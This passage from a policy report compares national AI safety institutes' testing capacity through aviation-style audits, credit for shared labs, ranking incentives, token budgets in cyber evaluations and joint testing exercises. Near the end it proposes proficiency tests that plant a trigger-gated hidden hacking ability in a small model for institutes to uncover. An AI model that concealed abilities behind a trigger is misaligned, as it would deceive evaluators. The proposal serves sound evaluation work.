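| 7. Can staff repeat an earlier test from their own records? | 5 | A repeat of one test that the auditors choose during the visit |
| 8. Did the body test each state-funded model before its release? | 6 | Release dates, test dates and the level of access for each model |
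| 9. Has the body retested state-funded models after major updates? | 7 | Developers' lists of updates, and the results of later tests |
| 10. Does the body follow serious findings until someone resolves them? | 8 | The full history of three findings that the auditors choose |

Money is one item among the ten. Question 4 asks whether the budget matches the work, so a small state with a short list of models can pass with a modest budget. Question 7 is hard to prepare for, because testers will struggle to repeat a test if they did not record the model version, the settings or the number of attempts.

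An imaginary state has funded and released one national model, which has had no major updates, so question 9 does not apply yet. The auditors find that the grant contract guarantees access, that a published rule covers the choice of models, and that the testers have enough money and suitable training. The testers contain models properly, and they tested the national model before its release. The auditors therefore rate questions 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 satisfactory.

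The state fails the other three questions. It fails question 3 because the science ministry must approve every report. It fails question 7 because nobody saved the settings, so the testers cannot repeat the experiment that the auditors pick. It fails question 10 because the testers emailed the developer about three serious faults but never checked whether it had fixed them. The score is 6 ÷ 9 × 100, or 67%.

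The state could reach 78% by correcting any one of these failings. Saving the settings of future tests would be by far the easiest fix, but it would leave the three faults in a model that people are already using. Auditors should therefore publish a result for each element as well as the total. This state would get 100% for elements 1, 2, 4 and 6, 50% for elements 3 and 5, and zero for element 8. With only nine applicable questions, each is worth 11 points, so the total is too coarse for a ranking.

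An AI audit would also need an equivalent of the significant safety concern. It could apply when a government keeps a model in public use after it has failed that government's minimum requirements. The auditors could tell other participating states at once that a concern exists, but they should be more careful than ICAO about sharing the details. Technical information about poor airline supervision helps other regulators, but an exact account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help an attacker.

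The total could be compared with a country's model-building, as ICAO compared its score with air traffic. A regression would not work, because there are only about a dozen institutes and no AI equivalent of a flight departure. Counting models would give the same weight to one used by a few researchers as to one used in every hospital. Participating states would instead have to agree on minimum scores by judgement. They might choose 50% for a state that only buys AI systems, 70% for one that funds a national model and 85% for one that funds a model meant to match the world's best.

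On that invented scale, the imaginary state has a margin of −3 points. If it started a more ambitious programme, its margin would drop to −18, which would usefully show that its testers were unprepared for the new model. But if it stopped funding models, the margin would rise to +17, even though the faulty model might still be in use. The state should therefore keep the higher minimum until it withdraws that model.

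### What AI lacks, and how audits could still begin

ICAO's auditors work from agreed standards, drawing their questions from the international convention on civil aviation, its technical annexes and ICAO's detailed guidance. The AI institutes' joint guidance covers evaluation methods but does not define an adequate national system. Until states agree on a definition, auditors could check whether an institute follows its own published procedures, though an institute with low standards could pass.

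AI also has no treaty that requires states to admit auditors. In aviation, each state signs a memorandum with ICAO that obliges it to answer information requests, but ICAO's member states have only urged one another to accept scheduled visits unless they have compelling reasons to refuse. Pressure to accept them comes partly from other governments, which can see a state's audit results and act on them. A country that refused an AI audit today would face no comparable consequence.

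Neutral auditors would be hard to find because most people able to judge a dangerous-capability evaluation work for the institutes that need auditing or for the companies whose models those institutes test. ICAO also borrows its auditors from governments, but it trains them, assesses them on the job and puts their work through a technical review. AI institutes could copy that method, though few states would let a rival's experts read secret findings about cyberattacks. Some states might accept auditors with security clearance from a trusted third country.

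AI also changes much faster than aviation. ICAO's 2020 audit questions remained in use until mid-2025, while an OpenAI model solved the UK institute's hardened network the first time the institute used that network. An audit question that required a particular test could be obsolete before the auditors arrived. Questions would stay useful longer if they covered how an institute notices that a test has become too easy and how quickly it replaces the test.

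These gaps rule out a universal, compulsory programme for now, but willing states could begin without one. Members of the institutes' network could first answer a common set of questions about themselves. Partners could then check the documents remotely and visit to examine the practical work. ICAO is taking a similar first step with national safety programmes, which are a broader system for managing aviation risks. ICAO has little information about these programmes worldwide, so in a draft plan it asks every state to complete a self-assessment by the end of 2026.

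ICAO also piloted a new audit method for these programmes in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechia, Italy and Singapore. The auditors rated how mature each part of a programme was instead of passing or failing it. When ICAO added the new questions to its regular audits, it went back to "satisfactory" and "not satisfactory" for consistency. A trial audit for AI could save time by starting with these simpler marks.

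Voluntary audits would be useful even if the best-run institutes volunteered first and states with the most to hide stayed away. The volunteers' average score would then make the world look better prepared than it is, but each participant would still learn where its own system was weak. A state that paid for national models but refused an audit would also have to explain why to its own legislature.

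A pilot study could also test whether the questions are reliable by having two teams audit the same institute separately and compare their marks. If the teams disagreed on two of nine questions, with the same team giving the higher mark both times, their scores would differ by 22 points, and the questions would need rewriting before anyone used them to compare countries.

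## The case against comparing countries one by one

Budgets, published results, ratios and audits all give each country its own figure. A sceptic can object to that whole approach because governments can share testing, a published ranking changes how governments behave, and some of their work has to stay secret.

### Why a low national figure may be sensible

Testing has high fixed costs. At the invented prices used earlier, $12 million a year for a team and $1.5 million for each model, ten countries that each build a team spend $120 million a year before they test anything, and many of them will then test the same American and Chinese models. If they shared three teams instead, they would spend $36 million and have $84 million left, enough for 56 tests. Governments can also share a finding, such as a report on how well a model attacks computer networks, without making it less useful to any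 of them.

Several proposals for the institutes' network follow this logic. In *AI Safety Institutes*, an opinion essay on the OECD's AI policy website, Variengien and Martinet suggest that countries could divide testing by region or by subject. In *Safer together*, a post on the same website, The Future Society, a policy organisation, similarly suggests that some institutes could concentrate on responding to incidents and others on technical evaluations. All could recognise one another's results, so that developers would not face the same test ten times. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) recommend that the network choose work in which members achieve more together than separately.

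CSIS also wanted members to use their different strengths, with those that had mature institutes, such as the UK, the United States and Singapore, taking on more than Kenya or Australia. But in 2024 it thought it was too early to assign fixed roles, because most institutes were only months old.

None of these papers opposes comparing countries, and CSIS itself compared members' budgets. But if governments adopted their proposals, simple national figures would mislead. An institute that specialised in biological risks would look weak on cyberattacks, and a government that paid a neighbour to do its testing would seem to have no testers.

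Aviation regulators have faced this problem for decades. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011) explains that some states have too few flights to keep a full-time expert busy in every subject, or pay too little to attract one. The shortage is still severe. In the analysis behind its draft 2026–2028 safety plan, ICAO found that only 41.71% of states had a satisfactory way to staff their oversight authorities adequately. The score for recruiting and keeping qualified technical staff was 53.51%. ICAO therefore encourages states that cannot build an effective system alone to set up regional safety oversight organisations, such as the Pacific Aviation Safety Office and the European Aviation Safety Agency, which employ experts on behalf of several governments.

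### What a government cannot hand over

One reply to the sceptic comes from aviation, where a state may delegate tasks but not responsibility. A regional organisation can inspect an airline for a member state, for example, but the manual requires the state to keep the minimum capability it needs to meet its own obligations and to be able to monitor the delegated work at all times. Some regional organisations may issue an airline's certificate, but the national authority still has to supervise the airline from day to day.

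The one exception is for aircraft leased across borders. The country where an aircraft is registered can transfer some duties, and the responsibility for them, to the country where the airline is based. ICAO advises the country of registration to check beforehand that the other country can carry out those duties. A similar agreement could suit a government that runs a model another state has built, since it is better placed than that state to see how people use the model and what goes wrong.

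Applied to AI, the aviation rule would let a state delegate designing tests, running them and maintaining secure computers. The state would still have to get access to the models it funds, decide whether to release them and make developers fix serious faults. To do this, it needs at least a few people who can tell a good test report from a bad one and notice when a partner has left out an important risk. Having no evaluation staff is therefore a bad sign even for a country with excellent partners, though having only a few may be fine.

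Sharing also works better for some models than for others. Many governments want to know what the strongest American models can do, so a partner will probably test those anyway. A foreign institute has little reason to examine a small model that another government funded for its own schools, and the institute's testers may not speak the language. Such a model may go untested unless that government arranges a test.

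Partners can also withdraw their help. The Future Society supports specialisation but warns that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could end cooperation, which would harm an institute that depends on others for critical work. In September 2026, Washington asked companies to hold new models back from British testers, which showed that even close allies can interrupt access. Any third country that relied on British findings would also have been exposed to the interruption, despite having no part in the dispute.

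A government that relies on a partner for testing may never see some of the results. Variengien and Martinet point out that only authorised government bodies may be able to run certain national-security tests, and that information about what a model can do is often commercially sensitive. The government could therefore receive only the harmless findings.

### How to credit a shared laboratory

If states share testing, anyone comparing them needs a rule for dividing the credit. Suppose three states fund one laboratory that costs $30 million a year and can test ten models in that time, an average of $3 million each. The large state pays $18 million and has a written right to commission six tests a year. The medium state pays $9 million and may commission two. The small state pays $3 million but has no written right to any tests, and relies on the laboratory's director to give it one of the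 remaining two.

| State | Yearly payment | Tests it may commission | Full credit | Credit by contribution | Credit by written right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $18 million | 6 | $30 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Medium | $9 million | 2 | $30 million | $9 million | $6 million |
| Small | $3 million | 0 | $30 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Total | $30 million | 8 | $90 million | $30 million | $24 million |

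Giving each country full credit for the shared laboratory counts it three times and favors the state that pays least. If the small state spends $100 million a year on a national model, its evaluation-to-building ratio is 30%, although it pays only $3 million for testing and cannot require anyone to test the model.

**Under credit by contribution, countries' credits add up to the real budget.** This method resembles the CSIS proposal to give network members a say in proportion to the money, time and expertise they put in. The small state's ratio falls to 3%, which accurately reflects its spending. But the state could pay and still learn nothing about its own model if the director gave both spare places to other countries.

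If states get credit only for tests they have a written right to obtain, the score measures what each state can count on. The small state scores zero until it negotiates such a right, which gives its government a good reason to ask for one. The score leaves out informal help, even if the laboratory provides it every year, because that help could end if the states quarrelled. A score that had included it would then be wrong when it mattered most.

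A state's written right is the best measure of its capacity, and its contributions belong in the separate comparison of budgets. This rule needs two refinements, because two states cannot both use the same place in a laboratory's limited time, but all three can read the same report. A comparison should list the reports each state is entitled to receive, and count each report in full for every state entitled to it.

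The other refinement is to adjust the credit for how much notice a partner must give before cancelling, because a right it can cancel next month is worth less than one it must honour for a year. If the medium state's agreement has a six-month notice period, only one of its two yearly tests is secure at any time, so its credit should be $3 million instead of $6 million.

Aviation has precedents for giving weight to formal agreements. Radu's (2017) slides on regional oversight distinguish three arrangements: advice without a formal agreement to delegate tasks, practical help under a binding agreement, and legally binding delegation that includes issuing certificates. An AI comparison could record informal advice but give it no credit.

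The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also begun to recognise shared capacity. It used to require a foreign airline to hold a certificate from its own state. Since January 2025, it can accept one from a regional organisation if the airline's state is a member, under the rule *Foreign Air Operator Certificates Issued by a Regional Safety Oversight Organization* (2024). The FAA still reviews each certificate before accepting it. Two of the three industry and labour associations that commented opposed the change, and European Commission officials raised concerns. An AI institute that wants other governments to accept its results would probably face similar resistance.

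### When governments chase the ranking

Under Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target stops measuring well. People look for the easiest way to raise the number, which may do little to improve what the number was supposed to show. Suppose a ministry transfers 40 computer security staff to an institute with 20 testers. The published headcount triples, but if the new staff keep doing their old jobs, the institute can test no more models than before. A government could also rename an existing laboratory as an AI safety institute, or pad its list of published tests.

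The World Bank's former Ease of Doing Business index shows how strongly governments can respond to a ranking. It scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) combined statistical evidence, an experiment with professional investors and a study of India. It found that governments chose reforms to improve their rank, and that the rankings affected how investors judged opportunities in a country. The Bank intended this pressure, and in 2005 its staff defended using a single rank by comparing it to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". A year later King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced that he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010.

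India rose from 142nd place in the World Bank's business ranking in 2014 to 63rd in the 2020 edition, according to Swarajya's *Ease of Doing Business*. But the World Bank assessed only Delhi and Mumbai. Carnegie Endowment (2017) warned that this method encouraged reforms in a few cities, and that written rules may have little to do with what businesses experience where officials enforce them poorly.

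Critics disagreed about how much the reforms in those two cities were worth. The policy analyst Richard Rossow accepted that they were real, but complained in *The Un-Ease Of Doing Business After India's Anti-Reforms* that the government had been moving backwards on matters the index did not cover, so its rank did not suffer. A researcher interviewed in Centre for Civil Society's *Delhi's Reforms To Improve Ease Of Doing Business Largely Window-Dressing* rated even Delhi's reforms less highly.

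Goodhart's law explains at most part of India's rise, however, because the World Bank also changed its method. A Center for Global Development article republished by Scroll.in argued that the Bank should not have advertised "jumps" in rank when it knew the figures were not comparable over time. Some of the 79 places India gained may therefore be due to the change in method rather than to better rules or gaming.

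The index also led to some useful work. India ranked 183rd for construction permits in the 2016 edition, when getting one took 33 procedures and 191 days. Brookings' *How one country responded to disappointing Doing Business scores* describes a feedback exercise which found that early reforms had not gone far enough to make a difference in practice. Delhi's municipal corporation then acted on most of the recommendations, and two further rounds of feedback checked what it had done. Without the poor score, the city might not have made the effort.

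An index of national AI evaluation capacity should cover every major risk. One that counted only cyber tests would encourage institutes to neglect biological risks, much as the World Bank's method encouraged India to concentrate on two cities. Scorers should also ask the people on the receiving end, as the Delhi exercise did. A developer can confirm whether an institute sent it a serious finding and checked the fix, which a ministry would find harder to fake than a headcount. When the method changes, scorers should recalculate earlier years' scores before announcing that any country has improved.

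It is harder to decide whether to publish ranks at all. Doshi and colleagues argue that raw data attracts much less public attention than a comparison does. Steve Hanke of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the World Bank's ranks, arguing that the report would be useless as a policy tool without them. If they are right, dropping the ranks would reduce the temptation for governments to cheat, but also the pressure on them to improve.

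For AI, the ranks are probably not worth keeping. There are so few institutes that differences in how governments count staff and money could easily change the order. A better option is to publish each indicator beside an agreed minimum, such as a written right to test every state-funded model. This would still embarrass governments below the minimum, but those above it would gain nothing from inflating their figures to overtake a neighbour. Some would still cheat to reach the minimum, so checks should concentrate on countries just above it.

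### Capacity that has to stay secret

Public indicators favour open states because they miss what intelligence agencies test in secret. Pressure to publish could also help attackers and put test questions into training data. Later models might then do well on those questions without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

Canada's AI safety institute favours as much transparency as possible, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. It wants evaluators to state the purpose and method of each test clearly, but would let them withhold sensitive details, including data on weapons and cyberattacks and the techniques testers use to get past a model's safeguards.

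A national comparison needs only summary figures, which the Canadian approach treats as public. That answers much of the objection, but not for agencies that keep even their size secret.

For agencies with secret staff, a range is more accurate than a single number. Suppose one country publishes a count of 40 testers and has no secret ones. Another publishes 10, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance confirms that it has between 20 and 50 more. The second country's range is 30 to 60, so nobody can tell which has more, and the comparison should not rank them. If no independent body had confirmed the secret staff, the entry should read "at least 10", because giving credit for unconfirmed claims would let any government hide a weak institute by calling its work classified.

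The argument from secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the argument for sharing. A small state can sensibly rely on a stronger partner only if it knows what that partner can test and which findings it will share. An agency that keeps both secret may protect its own country well, but other governments cannot count on its help when they plan, and a comparison should not treat that help as part of their capacity.

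## Do larger budgets and more computing produce better tests?

People who compare institutes by money, staff and computing assume that more of these leads to better tests. They expect a well-funded institute to find a model's abilities sooner, including some that a cheaper test would miss. Critics expect extra money to stop helping fairly quickly. They think results depend more on which tasks the testers choose, how they write the instructions and whether they notice their own mistakes, so two institutes with the same budget could reach different conclusions about the same model.

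Researchers can check both predictions by giving one model different amounts of computing on the same test, or by asking several institutes to test the same model. Governments have done both since 2024, but not enough to settle the argument.

### Counting evaluation compute

Analysts could count evaluation compute in processor hours, in money or in donated credits, depending on where the model runs.

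Chip-hours are a suitable measure of computing for models that an institute runs on its own machines, such as open-weight models. An institute that reserves 100 chips for a year has 876,000 chip-hours available. If its tests keep the chips busy for a fifth of that time, it uses about 175,000, so a fair count would include only the hours used.

Testers usually access a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers. The developer charges by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. This spending should be easy to find in an institute's accounts, but prices change, so comparing years also requires the number of tokens used.

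Developers can also give testers free credits to use a model. These credits add nothing to an institute's budget, although they may be worth a lot at list prices. A comparison should count them at those prices on a separate line, because the company whose model is being tested controls the supply.

No institute appears to publish any of these figures. The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, through the UK's AI Research Resource and its programme to build a very large supercomputer. That is about 23 times the institute's yearly budget, but the institute shares these machines with other users, and priority access doesn't show how much computing it uses. Its testers might use only 1% of a supercomputer even if their jobs always ran first. They also can't run most closed models there, because developers rarely share the weights.

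### What a larger token limit reveals

The best evidence for the supporters comes from the UK institute (UK AISI), which warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can make models look less capable than they are (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The warning comes from UK AISI's briefing *More compute, more capability*, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind it.

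For the cyber part, the testers gave ten models 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. A model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. When its record of earlier work grew too long, the software replaced part of it with a summary so the model could continue. The testers also told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. They recorded how many tokens each successful attempt needed, so they could calculate what the results would have been under a lower limit.

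The institute summarised the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The higher limit also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

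Tight token limits cut off the longest tasks first. For example, no model completed the 20-hour network takeover from the Mythos Preview test with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the institute had stopped every attempt at 2.5 million, it would have reported no complete takeovers and might have told ministers that the danger was still some way off.

UK AISI still used a low limit, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, when it compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. Its estimate of how far open-weight models lag therefore applies to that limit, and could be too high or too low for an attacker willing to spend more.

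These experiments cost little. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes earlier work with the security company Irregular, reports that an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. The US centre's $10 million appropriation would cover that about 2,800 times. Newer models may cost more per token, but the running cost of this test hardly explains why one institute would do it and another would not.

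Harder tasks could change that, because each similar gain in success requires doubling the token limit. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, so achieving the same gain again would require a limit of 1 billion. UK AISI estimates that tasks that take a person a week already need billions of tokens. If the most expensive attempt in the earlier work used its full 50 million tokens, an attempt using a billion would cost up to $1,200. Five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost up to $426,000 per model, which a small institute could not afford for many models.

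### Where extra tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues also tested six models on tasks outside cybersecurity, and the benefit of a larger limit varied widely. The table shows the average gain across models when the limit rises from the highest that other evaluators typically use to the highest in the experiment.

| Test | Typical limit (tokens) | Highest limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
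|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual limits are already generous. That does not explain the result on HealthBench, where multiplying the limit by 625 made almost no difference. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak. If so, an institute that studies biological risks by asking models questions may gain less from a larger computing budget than one that studies cyberattacks.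 None of these experiments covered biological weapons, so this is only a guess.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether it was right, but by only 9.3 points when they did not. Giving this feedback costs almost nothing, and it changed the score more than the larger token limit did.

An earlier experiment supports the critics more directly. In 2025, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the gains from larger token budgets had tailed off before 1 million tokens. One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed, but doubling its limit to 5 million hardly increased the number it solved, apparently because it kept using tokens on approaches that didn't work.

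The two sets of results are compatible because the newer models in the UK experiments made much better use of long attempts. Extra computing therefore reveals more about what a strong model can do than a weak one. A government that tests only a modest national model may need little extra computing, but the same small limit will probably lead to underestimates of the strongest foreign models.

For comparisons between countries, the token limit on each test is more informative than an institute's total evaluation compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of limits. An index could record each institute's token limit and whether the success rate was still rising when testing stopped. If it was, the published score is a minimum.

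### How testing affects the chance of a warning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) use a mathematical model in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger and assume officials would want to know when a system crosses a set threshold. Testers judge a system's level by the most dangerous thing they have caught it doing, so in this model they can underestimate the danger but not overestimate it.

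Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where the tests are more sensitive. If the rate is the same everywhere above the threshold, the formula is:

Chance of noticing the crossing = 1 − e^(−k × d)

Here k is the detection rate, d is how far the system has passed the threshold, and e is about 2.718. A system that has only just crossed the threshold is easy to miss, and the chance of detecting it grows as it becomes more dangerous.

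In the paper's first example, one set of tests has four times the detection rate of another, and the danger rises by one unit each period. Testers notice that a system has crossed the danger threshold after half a period on average with the better tests, and after one and a half periods with the weaker ones. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these figures. At those rates, by the time a system is one unit past the threshold, there is an 86% chance that testers have noticed with the better tests and a 39% chance with the weaker ones.

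The formula also implies diminishing returns. Doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 raises that chance from 39% to 63%, but doubling the rate from 2 to 4 raises the chance only from 86% to 98%.

How an institute divides its effort also matters. In the paper's second example, testers have prepared almost nothing for dangers more than one unit past the threshold. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 0.1 to 0.4 with the weaker tests, and from almost zero to about 0.1 with the better ones. An institute could therefore spend heavily on tests that current models already pass and still get no warning about the next generation.

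This supports the case for funding tests early, but it cannot settle the argument about resources. In their simulations, Bova and colleagues assume that similar amounts of work produce similar detection rates, which is close to what the critics dispute. They chose the rates for illustration and acknowledge that real ones are hard to infer from published evaluations.

### What a fixed budget buys as costs rise

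A testing budget that is adequate this year may soon be too small. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined model prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. It found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of reaching any fixed level of performance was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. Each token was getting cheaper, but the best models were larger and used far more tokens to reason.

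Suppose a fixed budget pays for 324 test runs today. The table shows what it would buy if these trends continued.

| What the institute tests | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| The best model, with costs rising 3 times a year | 108 runs | 36 runs |
| The best model, with costs rising 18 times a year | 18 runs | 1 run |
| Today's level of performance, with prices falling 5 times a year | 1,620 runs | 8,100 runs |
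| Today's level of performance, with prices falling 10 times a year | 3,240 runs | 32,400 runs |

The trends in the first two rows suggest that a flat government budget would not keep up with the cost of testing the strongest models. Applied to the UK's cyber tests, these trends would raise the cost per model from about $3,550 to between $32,000 and $1.15 million after two years. At the top of that range, testing ten models would cost more than the US centre's appropriation. The cost per model in the coverage formula would therefore need updating every year.

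The last two rows matter for national models that trail the best ones. A government whose model matches today's best models in two years could test it thoroughly for very little money. But attackers benefit from the same fall in prices, so an attack that costs too much today may soon be affordable.

These are rough projections. The data cover only April 2024 to November 2025, and the trend for the best models is based on just five to seven models per benchmark. None of the benchmarks measures a dangerous capability. Testers can also adapt, for example by setting a very high limit for a few hard tasks and a lower one for the rest. UK AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If this works, what an institute can find out would depend less on its computing budget.

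More money also can't immediately replace a test that has become too easy for models. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) relays an Axios report that models' hacking skills are improving faster than the benchmarks for them. A larger computing budget would not have kept the UK institute's hardened network useful as a test for any longer.

### When institutes test the same model

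Several joint exercises by the international network offer some evidence on whether institutes agree. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores on two simple public benchmarks.

| Institute | School mathematics, first result | School mathematics, after correction | Reading comprehension |
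|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The three institutes' first mathematics results differed by up to 6.5 points, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing their code and records, they traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software picked out the final answer. Correcting these problems cut the largest gap to 1.6 points. Singapore's first score was too low because of a technical fault that the institute might never have found by working alone.

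The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The American testers spent extra time refining theirs and scored 9.4 points more than the British, whose institute had a much larger budget. The gap shows that a modest amount of skilled work can change a result by more than many of the larger token limits did. It doesn't show that the American team was better, since the British chose to keep their instructions basic.

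A second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether results change with the language of the test. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes brought expertise in different languages, so differences between their results could reflect the languages as much as the testers.

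The third exercise, later in 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, two agents worked in nine languages, and two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. The models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. An institute that saves money by relying only on a model for marking could therefore report that an agent is safer than people would consider it.

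The three institutes in the cyber part began with the same settings and then varied them. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else they examined. One model solved 67.5% of tasks on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made much less difference. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The models could have worked around these faults, but the published success rates may still be too low.

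The third exercise provides little evidence on whether the institutes would have reached the same score independently, because they divided up the settings and analysed the results together. The network's members have continued to work in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) jointly tested whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use, a weakness the third exercise had revealed.

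### Testing the testers

Agreement between institutes is weak evidence of quality, because they could all make the same mistake. Laboratories in other fields check for this with proficiency testing. An organiser sends them identical samples whose contents it already knows, then compares each laboratory's results with those contents.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, uses such tests to choose the laboratories that may analyse samples from its inspections. The laboratories have to identify chemicals relevant to the treaty in samples that the organisation prepares. Missing a chemical counts against a laboratory, and so does reporting one that is not there, since a false report could lead to an unfounded accusation against a state. Laboratories must continue to perform well to keep their status, whatever their budgets.

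A proficiency test of AI institutes would need a model whose abilities the organiser knows, which is much harder to prepare than a chemical sample because nobody knows everything a large model can do. The 2024 exercise came closest, because three institutes tested the same model on the same questions, but there was no known true score to check their results against. No full proficiency test of AI institutes appears to have taken place in public.

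The organiser could get round the problem by planting a hidden ability in a small model. It would train the model to solve a particular kind of hacking task, then train it to fail at such tasks unless its instructions contain a certain phrase. Institutes would receive the model's weights but not the phrase, and try to discover what the model can do. The organiser should also send models with nothing hidden in them, to catch institutes that raise false alarms.

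Suppose each institute receives ten models, five of which have a planted ability. One institute identifies four of the five and raises no false alarms. Another reports that all ten are dangerous. The second has found every planted ability, but officials could not act on its reports because half of them are wrong. The organiser should therefore publish the share of planted abilities each institute found and the share of harmless models it reported as dangerous.

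The organiser would have to be independent of the institutes and keep the answers secret until everyone had reported. It would need new models for every round, because institutes would learn to look for the tricks used in earlier ones. Planting harmless abilities, such as solving an invented type of puzzle, would let more countries take part without the risk of spreading a dangerous model. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one learned in ordinary training, so a good result would not guarantee success with a real model.

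A proficiency test could also address the dispute over resources. In one round, institutes would use whatever money and computing they normally have. In another, with different models of similar difficulty, they would all have the same number of tokens and days. If the best-funded institutes did better in the first round but not in the second, resources would probably explain their lead. If they led both times, their skill or methods would probably explain more of it. With only about a dozen institutes, the organiser would need several rounds before it could draw conclusions from small differences.

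## Do country scores predict failures?

A country score works as a warning only if governments that score badly go on to miss more faults than governments that score well. Testing this requires scores for many countries from before the failures happened, and a reliable record of those failures. Some indices of government readiness for AI are several years old, but the most detailed scores for handling the risks of advanced AI date only from November 2026. Few states keep a record of AI failures, so the evidence on prediction has to come from aviation and public health.

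### The World Internet Conference assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the fullest attempt to score how countries prepare for the risks of advanced AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese universities, the Beijing institute and the conference. Companies that build AI models, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, also contributed, as did experts from other countries.

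The assessment examines how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. It uses 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The indicators are based on 130 conditions, which researchers marked "yes" or "no" from public documents. They recorded laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026, and counted actions such as fines or emergency exercises from January 2024 up to that date. A "no" means they found no evidence in the sources they searched, and they acknowledge that the arrangement may still exist.

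Each country gets a tier on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The authors describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They do not combine the tiers into a total, and they warn against treating them as a ranking. But their charts show each country's tiers, so anyone could convert the letters to points and publish a league table, which would give governments the usual reasons to game it.

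| Dimension | Assessments in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Technical safety and evaluation has four indicators, making 96 assessments across 24 countries, of which 33 reached tier S or A. As in the aviation audits, governments have made more progress on rules and institutions than on practical work.

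### How a country earns its tier for testing

Indicator 2.3 comes closest to evaluation capacity. It covers red teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and tests of complete AI systems. Researchers check four conditions:

1. Domestic institutions have published red-team results for specific models or systems.
2. The country has arrangements for assessing safety before deployment or release.
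3. Domestic institutions have published evaluations of complete systems or AI agents.
4. Officials have issued guidance on red teaming or evaluation methods.

The scorer starts at tier S and stops at the first rule the country satisfies.

| Tier | Conditions the country must meet |
|---|---|
| S | 1, 2 and 3 |
| A | 1 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4 |
| B | 1 alone, or 2 with either 3 or 4 |
| C | Any one of 2, 3 and 4 |
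| D | None of the above |

Fewer than 40% of the countries reached tier S or A on this indicator, which means nine at most.

The rules can produce odd results. Suppose one country has no government testers, but a company there publishes red-team results for its chatbot and an evaluation of its AI agent. That country meets conditions 1 and 3 and gets an A. Suppose another requires a safety review before release, has official guidance on testing methods, and runs a government institute that red-teams every state-funded model but keeps the findings secret. That country meets only conditions 2 and 4 and gets a B.

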